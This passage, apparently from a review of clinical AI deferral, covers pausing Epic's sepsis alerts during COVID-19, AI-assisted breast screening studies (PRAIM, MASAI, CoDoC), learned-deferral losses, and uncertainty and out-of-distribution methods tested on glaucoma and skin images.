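When a hospital pauses a model, the model abstains on every patient at once. This works as a deferral if staff keep looking for sepsis themselves. To pause in time, a hospital needs an early sign that something has changed and a way to check whether the alerts are still right.

Hospitals can calculate the alert rate the same day. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. A rule requiring a review when the share exceeded 10% would have triggered one by the end of the second week, at least a week before Michigan's pause. The number of alerts would have given no warning at that point, because 911 a day was normal even though the number of patients had fallen. These figures pool 24 hospitals, though, and the share at a single hospital would fluctuate more.

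The model's inputs also arrive within hours or days. A hospital can compare this week's temperatures, laboratory results and ages with last month's to help find the cause of a change. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a model predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate when new data software recorded the same measurements differently. Monitoring inputs can reveal a fault like this quickly, but it can't show how many alerts are wrong.

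Checking calibration against later diagnoses comes closer to answering that question, but it takes weeks. Half of Michigan's sepsis patients were still in hospital more than nine days after onset, and hospitals usually assign billing codes after discharge. Before the pandemic, the model flagged about 22 new hospitalisations a day at Michigan, and 12% of them involved sepsis. A monitor would need about 360 flagged hospitalisations, or two and a half weeks of alerts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%. With the wait for diagnoses added, the result would have come no sooner than the nurses' complaints did.

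Recorded diagnoses can shift too. The supplement cites a study in which recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately after Medicare, the US public insurer, introduced new codes and payment groups. Criteria based on cultures, antibiotics and organ function give a faster answer, but an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis. Clinicians could check more quickly and directly by reading the records of perhaps 50 flagged patients and judging how many had sepsis, and of what kind.

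Staff reports mainly help detect false alarms, because a missed patient produces no alert to complain about. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that the first version caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments. If a change in patients had made the model send fewer alerts at Michigan, the nurses would probably have had little to report.

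### Who pauses the model and what replaces it

At Michigan, the hospital's clinical AI governing committee made the decision. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that every hospital have such a committee, and that it make reporting easy and tell staff what happened to their reports. The committee oversees the model as a whole. The section on Utah's prescription renewals covers the separate task of auditing individual escalations.

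A hospital can stop a model's alerts but keep computing its scores, which lets it test the model on the new patients before staff see alerts again. Michigan's scores continued until at least December 2020, and Kamran and colleagues included them in their study. Michigan eventually turned the alerts back on, since the first version of the model was sending them until the hospital adopted the second in November 2024. Neither the letter nor the study of alert numbers gives a condition for restarting them.

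The main replacement for the alerts is the care that clinicians already provide. In 84.8% of the sepsis hospitalisations that Kamran and colleagues studied, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. If the pre-pandemic figures still held, then for every 1,000 patients the pause put at most about 5 at risk of later treatment and spared staff at least 159 false alarms. Pausing a model this weak does little harm, but a hospital that depends on a better one would lose more and should have a substitute ready. COVID-19 would also set off older sepsis checklists, the obvious substitute, because they count fever, a fast pulse and fast breathing.

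Michigan could in principle have stopped the alerts only for patients with suspected COVID-19. This scope check would have kept the alerts for patients with ordinary bacterial infections, but it would have depended on quick and reliable coronavirus tests, which were scarce in April 2020.

### The second version

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis algorithm in February 2021 and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version uses several hundred or more small decision rules arranged in trees, with each tree correcting errors made by the earlier ones. Hospitals can train it on their own records. Epic also replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires suspected infection and signs of organ damage.

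Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases, which put it at 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. The table gives approximate counts per 1,000 visits or hospitalisations. The first column uses a different definition of sepsis, so the comparison is rough.

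| Per 1,000 | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 2, Michigan, 2024–25 | Version 2, MetroHealth (Ohio), 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 66 | 41 | 18 |
| Flagged | 22 | 25 | 11 |
| Missed | 44 | 16 | 7 |
| False alarms | 159 | about 160 | about 40 |

The second version has one rule for abstaining. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. The study therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, and they made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%, though many of them may have been so visibly ill on arrival that staff needed no alert. The rule covers only a missing test, so a patient with a new disease who has had a blood count still receives a score.

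Other evaluations also found that the new version ranks patients better, but most of its alerts are false. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi in one emergency department, where the AUROC was 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of the new version silently on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. It reached an AUROC of 0.89, but at the best-balanced threshold it flagged a fifth of all visits, and only 11.4% of those involved sepsis.

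Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to reduce the burden, as Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend, but muting can make the alerts less accurate. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version at three other Massachusetts hospitals, which ran it without local training. Its AUROC was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged the scores hour by hour, as staff would see them. There were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced alerts that would have come shortly before sepsis began.

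In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations had kept the original version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. A meta-analysis described in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* put the sepsis model's average AUROC at 0.65. Epic replied that most of the underlying studies had tested first-generation models and cited the four-system validation of the new version.

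None of these evaluations tested the new version during a sudden change like the one in 2020. Dutta and colleagues checked its performance every week from March to August 2024 and found no drift, but no new disease arrived in those months. Local training might eventually adapt the model to a new disease, but the copy at Mass General Brigham was trained on about 250,000 visits over five months. A hospital facing a new epidemic would have to decide what to do with the alerts long before it had that much data.

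## Breast screening where AI decides only the clear cases

Breast-screening software can decide only the scans it scores as clearly normal or clearly suspicious, and leave the rest to radiologists. This is more selective than Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts, which withdrew the model from every patient at once.

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, and if the suspicion remains, they recall the woman for further tests. Only about six in every 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time reading normal scans.

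### Two thresholds and a second look

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, call this division of work decision referral. Their network gives each woman's set of four images a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a more suspicious scan. Two thresholds determine what happens next:

1. If the score is below the lower threshold, the software tags the scan as normal and fills in a normal report for the radiologist to confirm.
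2. If the score is between the thresholds, the radiologist reads the scan without any hint from the software.
3. If the score is above the upper threshold, the radiologist also reads the scan without a hint. Should the radiologist judge it normal, a warning appears and asks for a second look. This is the safety net.

Withholding the warning until after the first reading limits automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

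The researchers chose the thresholds on one set of scans and tested them on another 82,851 from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. In their main setting, 3% of cancers in the first set scored below the lower threshold and 2% of normal scans scored above the upper one. The table compares this setting with two others, and with a radiologist or the AI working alone.

| Who decides | Cancers below lower threshold | Normal scans above upper threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scans correctly cleared by AI |
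|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | – | – | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | – | – | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Both, main setting | 3% | 2% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, AI clears more | 5% | 1% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, AI clears less | 1% | 5% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

In the main setting, the AI and a radiologist together found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than a radiologist alone, although the AI alone did worse than the radiologist on both measures. The AI was most reliable when its scores were very high or very low. Its AUROC was 0.982 on the scans it decided and 0.951 on all scans.

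These results come from a simulation on old scans, which assumes that radiologists accept every normal report and every warning. Vara, the Berlin company that developed the software, funded the work. The study counted only cancers found at screening, so it leaves out any that both radiologists missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can change measured sensitivity. The researchers tested a Google system on scans from 115,973 British women. Its sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at that screening, and 54.1% when they added those found over the following 39 months.

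### PRAIM: 461,818 women in Germany

Twelve German screening sites then used Vara's software in routine care. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, some of them Vara employees, reported the resulting study, PRAIM, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). Between July 2021 and February 2023, at least one of the two radiologists reading each woman's scans used the software for 260,739 women, and neither used it for another 201,079. Radiologists still read every scan, including those the software tagged as normal.

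The radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the software, and they could see the "normal" tags in their worklists before choosing. Some read the tagged scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual one for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. As a result, difficult scans were more often in the group without AI. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis to adjust for which radiologists read the scan and whether the software had tagged it as normal. They gave most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be in either group.

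| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, radiologists using AI found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) than those not using it, and recalled about as many women. Both findings rely heavily on the adjustment. Without it, the gain in cancers was less than half as large and the AI group had clearly more recalls, presumably because radiologists who recall many women also used the software more. The researchers checked their method with a placebo analysis, where the true effect should be zero, and got 0.8%. That is reassuring, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several per cent is still possible.

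The safety net accounts for much of the gain. In the AI group, 3,959 scans scored above the upper threshold. Radiologists had judged 2,233 of these normal and were shown a warning. They accepted 1,077 warnings, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers found in that group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong, because the second radiologist might have caught some of them. In the earlier simulation, one radiologist alone missed about 13% of the cancers that a pair found. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer.

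More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and may never become harmful. The adjusted rate of DCIS was 1.4 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 0.8 per 1,000 screened without it. For invasive cancers the rates were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Finding more DCIS might prevent later cancers or lead to unnecessary treatment, and only follow-up over several years can show which.

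The software tagged 262,055 scans (56.7%) as normal, and radiologists found 45 cancers among them. In the group without AI, they found 25 among 107,164 tagged scans, or 2.3 per 10,000. In the AI group, where at least one radiologist had worked with the tag in view, they found 20 among 154,891, or 1.3 per 10,000. The lower rate may be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their scans, but automation bias would produce the same pattern. Radiologists also spent a median of 16 seconds reading tagged scans, compared with 30 seconds for scans with no tag or warning.

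Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Radiologists would have had 56.7% less to read, recalls would have been 15.0% lower than without AI, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher. This calculation subtracts the cancers that radiologists found among the tagged scans, but it can't account for the ones they missed, and they may have missed more if the tags made them less attentive.

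### What the randomised MASAI trial adds

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to breast screening with AI and 52,872 to ordinary double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The trial used Transpara, software made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read scans with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

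MASAI followed the women long enough to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next and are the best available measure of what screening missed. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women and 93 (HealthDay, 2026). The difference could be due to chance, but it met the trial's standard for showing that AI was no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

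MASAI is much stronger evidence than PRAIM that AI-supported screening finds more cancers, because radiologists could not choose which women went into each group. However, it tested a different product and a more cautious rule, under which a low score reduced the number of radiologists reading a scan from two to one. Neither study directly tested leaving some scans unread by radiologists, which would save the most work.

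### Scoring the model and the clinician together

The simulation by Leibig and colleagues shows why a deferral system needs a single score for the model and the clinician together. Their AI alone performed worse than a radiologist, and a hospital might have rejected it for that reason, even though it improved screening when used with radiologists.

Scoring the model alone can also mislead in the other direction. A developer can usually lower selective risk, the error rate among the cases the model answers, by making the model abstain more often, whatever happens to the patients it hands over. In an invented example, a model answers 600 of 1,000 scans and gets 6 wrong, while clinicians read the other 400 and get 40 wrong, for 46 errors in all. The developer then raises the threshold so that the model answers only 400 scans and gets 2 wrong, halving its error rate from 1% to 0.5%. But clinicians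 make 8 errors on the 200 extra scans they now read, where the model had made 4, so the total rises to 50.

Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, turn this into a formal measure. If τ is the coverage, the share of cases that the model answers, then

joint risk(τ) = R_m(τ) + R_h(τ),

where R_m and R_h are the errors of the model and of the humans, each as a share of all patients. At τ = 1 this is the model's error rate, and at τ = 0 it is the doctors'. If the model's confidence says nothing about who is more likely to be right, the values in between lie on a straight line. If it is informative, the curve dips below both ends, and the lowest point shows how many cases to defer.

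One study tested joint systems, in which a model defers some cases to doctors, on ultrasound scans of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, each assessed by about 14 doctors. With a well-chosen threshold for deferring, all the joint systems did better than the doctors or the models alone, but deferring more cases than that made the results worse. The methods also ranked differently when combined with doctors than they did on the usual measures. One way of adjusting confidence looked unremarkable on those measures but gave the best results with doctors on patients similar to those in the training data.

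Joint risk weights all errors equally, which would be a mistake in cancer screening, so a programme should also report joint sensitivity and specificity. A score calculated from old readings assumes that clinicians read a deferred case as they would have if it had not been deferred. A later section examines this assumption.

### CoDoC learns when the clinician is the better judge

Decision referral defers to the clinician when the model's score is in the middle of the range, because the model is usually least reliable there. This is a good rule only if the clinician does better than the model on those cases. CoDoC, a system developed mainly at Google and DeepMind, learns from data which scores the clinician handles better. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, and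 *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the paper in 2023.

CoDoC treats the diagnostic model as finished and never changes it. This suits hospitals, which often buy software that regulators or contracts forbid them to modify. Methods that train the model and the deferral rule together come up in the next section. CoDoC needs only three facts about each past case: the model's score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease. It then works as follows:

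1. For each score, it estimates how often the clinician is right about patients with the disease and about patients without it. The model's answer is already known, because it calls every score above a fixed cut-off positive.
2. The hospital chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 to express how much it values sensitivity relative to specificity. CoDoC tries to maximise λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity for the model and clinician together.
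3. It calculates how much this total would change if the clinician decided the cases with a given score. Where the total would rise, CoDoC defers.

Suppose the past cases include 100 women with cancer and 10,000 without, and λ is 0.5. Finding one more cancer then counts as much as avoiding 100 false alarms. In one range of scores, the model would recall everyone, 5 women with cancer and 600 without. The clinician would find 4 of the cancers and clear 540 of the healthy women. Deferring would miss one cancer, equivalent to 100 false alarms, but avoid 540 false alarms, so CoDoC defers to the clinician. In the highest range, there are 40 women with cancer and 50 without, and the clinician would find 36 cancers and clear 40 healthy women. Deferring would miss four cancers, equivalent to 400 false alarms, and avoid only 40 false alarms, so the model decides.

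With few past cases, many pairs of thresholds can look equally good, and some will fail on new patients. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to avoid this. It did about as well as Leibig and colleagues' threshold search on large datasets and better on a small one.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on scans from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. When CoDoC deferred to the usual double reading, specificity was 96.9%, compared with 96.1% for double reading alone, and sensitivity was about the same (68.3% and 67.6%). The number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in false positives, although these specificities imply about 20%. A different setting raised sensitivity to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%. The researchers count that specificity as no worse than double reading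 because they allow a margin of five percentage points, but it means about 10 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women.

In a US test with another company's model, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. Only about 30 women in that test had cancer, so the sensitivity estimate is uncertain.

The tuberculosis results show that deferring to clinicians helps little when they are much less accurate than the AI. At three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, radiologists and five commercial programs had assessed chest X-rays to decide who needed a genetic sputum test. Combining CoDoC with three of the programs raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points at similar sensitivity, but required a radiologist to read one X-ray in every three or four. The other two programs, which were the most accurate, did not improve significantly.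 To find out whether any rule based on their scores could have helped, the researchers allowed up to ten separate ranges for deferral and fitted them directly to the test data, which would be invalid in a normal evaluation, but there was still almost no gain. The radiologists were so much less accurate than these two programs that the scores could hardly ever identify a patient whom a radiologist would assess better.

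All the CoDoC results come from past cases in which clinicians and software worked separately. They show what the rule could achieve if clinicians kept working the same way.

### When an unusual scan gets a confident score

Decision referral and CoDoC both act on the model's score, so neither can detect a scan from outside the validated population if its score looks ordinary. A breast implant, a new scanner or an update to the image-processing software could change the score without changing the woman's true risk.

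With decision referral, the harm from a wrong score depends on where the score falls. If it falls in the middle range, a radiologist reads the scan as usual. If it is too high, a radiologist may see a false warning, which wastes time and perhaps leads to an unnecessary recall. If it is too low, the software tags the scan as normal and the safety net is not triggered, because only a high score triggers it. In PRAIM, a radiologist would still have looked at this scan, probably for a few seconds. If programmes stop reading scans tagged as normal, nobody will look at it until the next screening or until the woman notices symptoms.

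Kelly and colleagues found clear evidence that the scanner can shift the AI's scores. Their AI would have recalled 6.3% of women scanned on an older Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% of those scanned on the newer Selenia Dimensions. They then ran the AI silently at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, with thresholds based on scans from about 2016. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers changed the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AI still ranked scans as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98, so the problem was where the thresholds had been set.

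That shift was easy to notice because it produced too many recalls. A shift in the other direction would lead the software to tag more scans as normal and, like a fall in sepsis alerts, would prompt few complaints. A programme could watch for it by tracking the share of scans tagged as normal. Vara set its thresholds to tag about 60% of scans, and the software tagged 56.7% in PRAIM. But the overall share can hide a problem with one machine. If a new scanner supplied 5% of the scans and the software tagged 90% of those as normal, the overall share would rise only from 56.7% to 58.4%. Programmes should track the share separately for each scanner.

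CoDoC can adapt to a new site if it has local data. Dvijotham and colleagues tested a mammography model at a US screening centre that was not in its training data, and the model alone became less accurate. They then fitted the deferral rule to 8,783 local cases, 139 of them with cancer. Depending on the setting, the combination had 6.9 percentage points higher sensitivity or 3.2 points higher specificity than the radiologists, and radiologists had to read fewer than half of the scans. The researchers report some improvement with as few as 40 local cases. At that centre's cancer rate, 40 randomly chosen women would probably include no more than one with cancer, so the centre would have to select cases with known outcomes.

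A clinic that has just replaced its scanner has no such cases. PRAIM allowed at least 200 days for cancer diagnoses to reach the records, and missed cancers can take years to appear. Until those outcomes are known, CoDoC would apply the rule it learned on the old machine. In the ultrasound study, the best results at unfamiliar hospitals and on unfamiliar machines required deferring more cases to doctors, and Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on familiar patients may not work there.

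The studies differ in how many unusual scans they included, which affects what their results can show.

| Study | Scans covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues | Siemens, Hologic and Fuji scanners | Other manufacturers' scanners (12.3% of scans, used only for training), interval cancers, women without normal follow-up |
| Eisemann and colleagues | Scanners from five manufacturers | 1,276 women with cancelled screenings or missing outcomes |
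| Dvijotham and colleagues | British and US mammograms, chest X-rays from Dhaka | In Dhaka, people under 15 and those without a valid X-ray or sputum test |
| Kelly and colleagues | Hologic, Siemens and GE scanners | Women with implants, women at higher risk, missing or extra views, poor images, women without follow-up |

PRAIM had the fewest exclusions, so its overall results probably include some unusual scans. But the paper doesn't report results by scanner or mention implants. Vara updated its AI models three times during the study, and the paper doesn't compare the versions. A serious problem in a small group could easily not show up in an average over 461,818 women.

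Google's system uses a scope check for some of these cases. It does not process scans of women with implants or scans with missing or extra views, so two human readers assess them as before. These exclusions reduce the workload saving only slightly. Replacing one of two readers for every woman would halve the number of human readings, not counting arbitration. Kelly and colleagues calculated a reduction of 46.4%, which implies that about 7% of women kept both human readers. A programme could treat a new scanner in the same way and keep two human readers for its scans until someone has checked the system's scores on them. The image file normally records the scanner model, so the programme could identify these scans.

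## Which warning signs survive a change of population in eye and skin images

The model score that decision referral and CoDoC rely on can look ordinary even when a scan is unfamiliar. Researchers have studied three other warning signs. Learned deferral trains a system on the past errors of both model and clinician (CoDoC is a simple form that uses only the model's score). Uncertainty methods measure how much an answer varies between slightly different versions of a network. Detectors of unfamiliar input measure how far an image lies from the training data, regardless of the model's answer. Tests on retinal and skin photographs show how well each works when the patients, diseases or cameras change.

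### "Defer" as an extra diagnosis

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learned deferral. Chow's rule charges the same penalty for every deferral. Madras and colleagues replace that penalty with the clinician's own loss on the case. If s is 1 for a deferred case and 0 otherwise, the total loss is

sum over cases of (1 − s) × loss(model) + s × loss(clinician).

This is provably equivalent to a fixed penalty when the clinician's loss is the same on every case, but in practice that loss varies. For example, a model that often misses melanomas without pigment should still answer if the doctor misses even more of them.

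Counting errors gives a poor target for training, because a small change in a network's weights usually leaves the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, provide a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A network that chooses between K diagnoses gets one more output, "defer", and the softmax function turns all K + 1 outputs into probabilities q. For a training case with true diagnosis y and expert answer m, the loss is

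−log q(y) − [m = y] × log q(defer),

where [m = y] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The first term always pushes up the probability of the true diagnosis. The second pushes up "defer", but only on cases that the expert got right.

Suppose that, among patients the model does not distinguish, diagnosis i is correct with probability p_i and the expert is right with probability e. The loss is lowest when the model outputs q(i) = p_i / (1 + e) for each diagnosis and q(defer) = e / (1 + e) for deferral. "Defer" has the highest output whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. With two diagnoses at 70% and 30% and an expert who is right 90% of the time, the outputs are 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47, so the model defers. If the expert is right only half the time, the outputs are 0.47, 0.20 and 0.33, so the model answers.

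This result applies to the patients and the expert in the training data, because Mozannar and Sontag assume that all the cases come from one population and all the expert answers from one source. If the training data contain only adults, nothing in training makes the "defer" output rise for an infant. The network computes that output from the same image features as the diagnoses, so both can be wrong for the same reasons.

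Training the model and the deferral rule together adds another risk. Mozannar and Sontag give an invented example in which the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups and the model can only draw a straight boundary. The best system sends the larger group to the expert and fits the model to the smaller one. The model performs poorly on the larger group, but this does no harm as long as the system defers those patients. If a new camera made some of them resemble the smaller group, the system would give them the model's diagnosis instead of the expert's.

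The expert's accuracy can change too. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, 2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They built a system that adjusts to such changes and tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, who tired during each day and partly recovered after midday breaks. Their system reached an average AUROC of 0.837 over 14 findings, compared with 0.792 for ordinary learned deferral. A hospital would probably gain less, because the researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make the differences between methods clearer.

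Mou and colleagues assume that the patient population does not change. Their system gives the model more cases when the radiologist is tired, so an unfamiliar patient who arrives at the end of a long day is less likely to reach a human.

### Seven ways to defer glaucoma photographs

Glaucoma gradually destroys nerve fibres in the eye and is a leading cause of blindness. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared seven deferral methods on retinal photographs from AIROGS, a dataset of 101,442 images. About 3% of the images show glaucoma, so their test set, a tenth of the total, contained roughly 300 cases. They expected uncertainty methods to cope better with unfamiliar images than learned deferral, and tested five:

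- **Softmax score.** If s is the model's probability of glaucoma, its uncertainty is 1 − 2 × |s − 0.5|. This is 1 when s is 0.5, and 0 when s is 0 or 1.
- **Deep ensemble.** Ten networks start training from different random weights, and each gives its own probability.
- **SWAG.** A network's weights keep moving during training. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights along the way and draws ten networks from it.
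- **Monte Carlo dropout.** One network processes the image ten times, each time with a random 20% of the units in a late layer switched off.
- **Bayesian neural network.** Training produces a normal distribution for every weight instead of a single value, and ten draws give ten networks.

The last four methods produce ten probabilities for each image and use their variance as the uncertainty. If five networks give 0.9 and five give 0.1, the variance is 0.16. If all ten give 0.5, the variance is zero, and the system keeps the image even though a probability of 0.5 doesn't indicate whether the eye has glaucoma.

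The other two methods have a "defer" output. The one-stage method trains a single network with a loss from *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024). The two-stage method trains an ensemble and then a small network that uses the ensemble's outputs to determine whether to defer.

Neither method learned from a clinician's answers. The two-stage loss replaces the [m = y] in Mozannar and Sontag's loss with the same β for every image. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would defer whenever its best answer had a probability below β, which is Chow's rule again. The study therefore tests whether a network can learn when it is likely to be wrong, but not whether it can learn which cases a clinician handles better.

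#### Familiar, noisy and blurred photographs

If a method defers the right images, accuracy on the remaining images should rise as it defers more. Wundram and Baumgartner measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. On familiar photographs, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the softmax score, SWAG and the Bayesian network, and fell with Monte Carlo dropout. With both learned methods, it rose at first but began to fall at about 15% deferral for one and about 40% for the other. The two-stage method had learned to defer mostly glaucoma images, including ones it would have classified correctly.

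All the methods were hard to adjust. Small changes in the cost settings of the learned methods caused large changes in how often they deferred. The uncertainty methods were overconfident, so most of their uncertainty scores were close to zero, and a slightly lower threshold could defer every image. For the Bayesian network, the useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. The next section covers conformal methods, which choose a threshold to keep errors below a set limit.

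The researchers then added five levels of blur and five of random noise to the test images. Blur made little difference, but with moderate noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved accuracy by deferring. The two-stage method became less accurate at every deferral rate because it deferred images it would have classified correctly. This supports the researchers' hypothesis, but only for faults that an image-quality check, like those used in eye screening, might catch first.

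#### A camera missing from the training data

A more realistic test used photographs from the Chákṣu dataset, taken with a camera not used for AIROGS. All seven methods failed at the basic task of recognising glaucoma.

| Method | AUROC, familiar | Sensitivity, familiar | AUROC, new camera | Sensitivity, new camera | Specificity, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.810 | 53.2% | 0.411 | 4.2% | 84.6% |
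| Deep ensemble | 0.852 | 49.4% | 0.532 | 4.2% | 97.4% |
| SWAG | 0.838 | 70.5% | 0.583 | 70.8% | 21.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.827 | 64.6% | 0.575 | 29.2% | 81.2% |
| Bayesian network | 0.799 | 39.0% | 0.606 | 16.7% | 91.5% |
| Learned, one-stage | 0.836 | 64.3% | 0.567 | 58.3% | 51.3% |
| Learned, two-stage | 0.818 | 44.2% | 0.569 | 0.0% | 99.1% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 24 glaucoma images and 117 others. Each figure is therefore imprecise, but chance can't explain such a large drop in all seven methods. The deep ensemble had the highest AUROC on familiar images but found only one of the 24 glaucoma cases. SWAG found 17, but only by labelling most healthy eyes as glaucoma too.

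Wundram and Baumgartner did not test deferral on these photographs because they reasoned that it would be meaningless with such poor models. But deferral would matter most here, because if a method's uncertainty had risen on nearly every image, the system would have sent those images to a clinician and avoided the errors. The study does not show whether any of the methods would have done this.

Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble may not be a reliable warning sign in a new population, because networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same misleading cue and give the same wrong answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that ensembles and Bayesian methods get worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs as their training data grow, because they measure how much uncertainty the data leave about the answer. With more data, the networks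 agree more often, including on images unlike any in the training data.

Learned deferral can also do better than it did here. *DeferredSeg* (2026) describes a system that outlines organs in medical images and defers individual pixels to experts. Tests that left out one of four scanning centres at a time suggest that this deferral can make the outlines more robust at an unfamiliar centre. Wundram and Baumgartner tested only two learned methods on one main dataset, and they plan to test more.

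### Scores for unfamiliar images

Some detectors work from the network's final outputs. The energy score uses the logits f_i, the raw class scores before softmax:

energy = −log(sum over classes of e^(f_i)).

Lower energy suggests a more familiar image. Suppose one image has logits of 5 and 1, and another has 1 and −3. The gap is 4 in both cases, so the model is 98.2% confident about both. Their energies are −5.0 and −1.0, so the energy score marks the second image as less familiar.

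Distance-based detectors use the network's internal features, the numbers it computes from an image before choosing a diagnosis. The Mahalanobis method calculates the average features z̄ of each diagnosis in the training data, and how much the features vary, as a covariance matrix Σ. An image with features z then has the squared distance

D² = (z − z̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − z̄)

from that diagnosis, and the distance to the nearest diagnosis is its score. The method measures each difference relative to the normal spread. If one feature usually varies by 10 and another by 1, and the two are unrelated, a difference of 10 in the first gives a distance of 1, while a difference of 3 in the second gives a distance of 3. A large change can therefore seem minor if the training images already varied a lot in that direction.

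### Google's skin classifier and the conditions it never saw

Google researchers had a classifier for 26 common skin conditions, but patients could have diseases missing from its training data. The 26 conditions made up about 80% of the cases in the researchers' teledermatology data, and hundreds of rarer conditions made up the rest. Giving a rare condition one of the 26 labels is an error. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) used some of these rare conditions to teach the network when to abstain.
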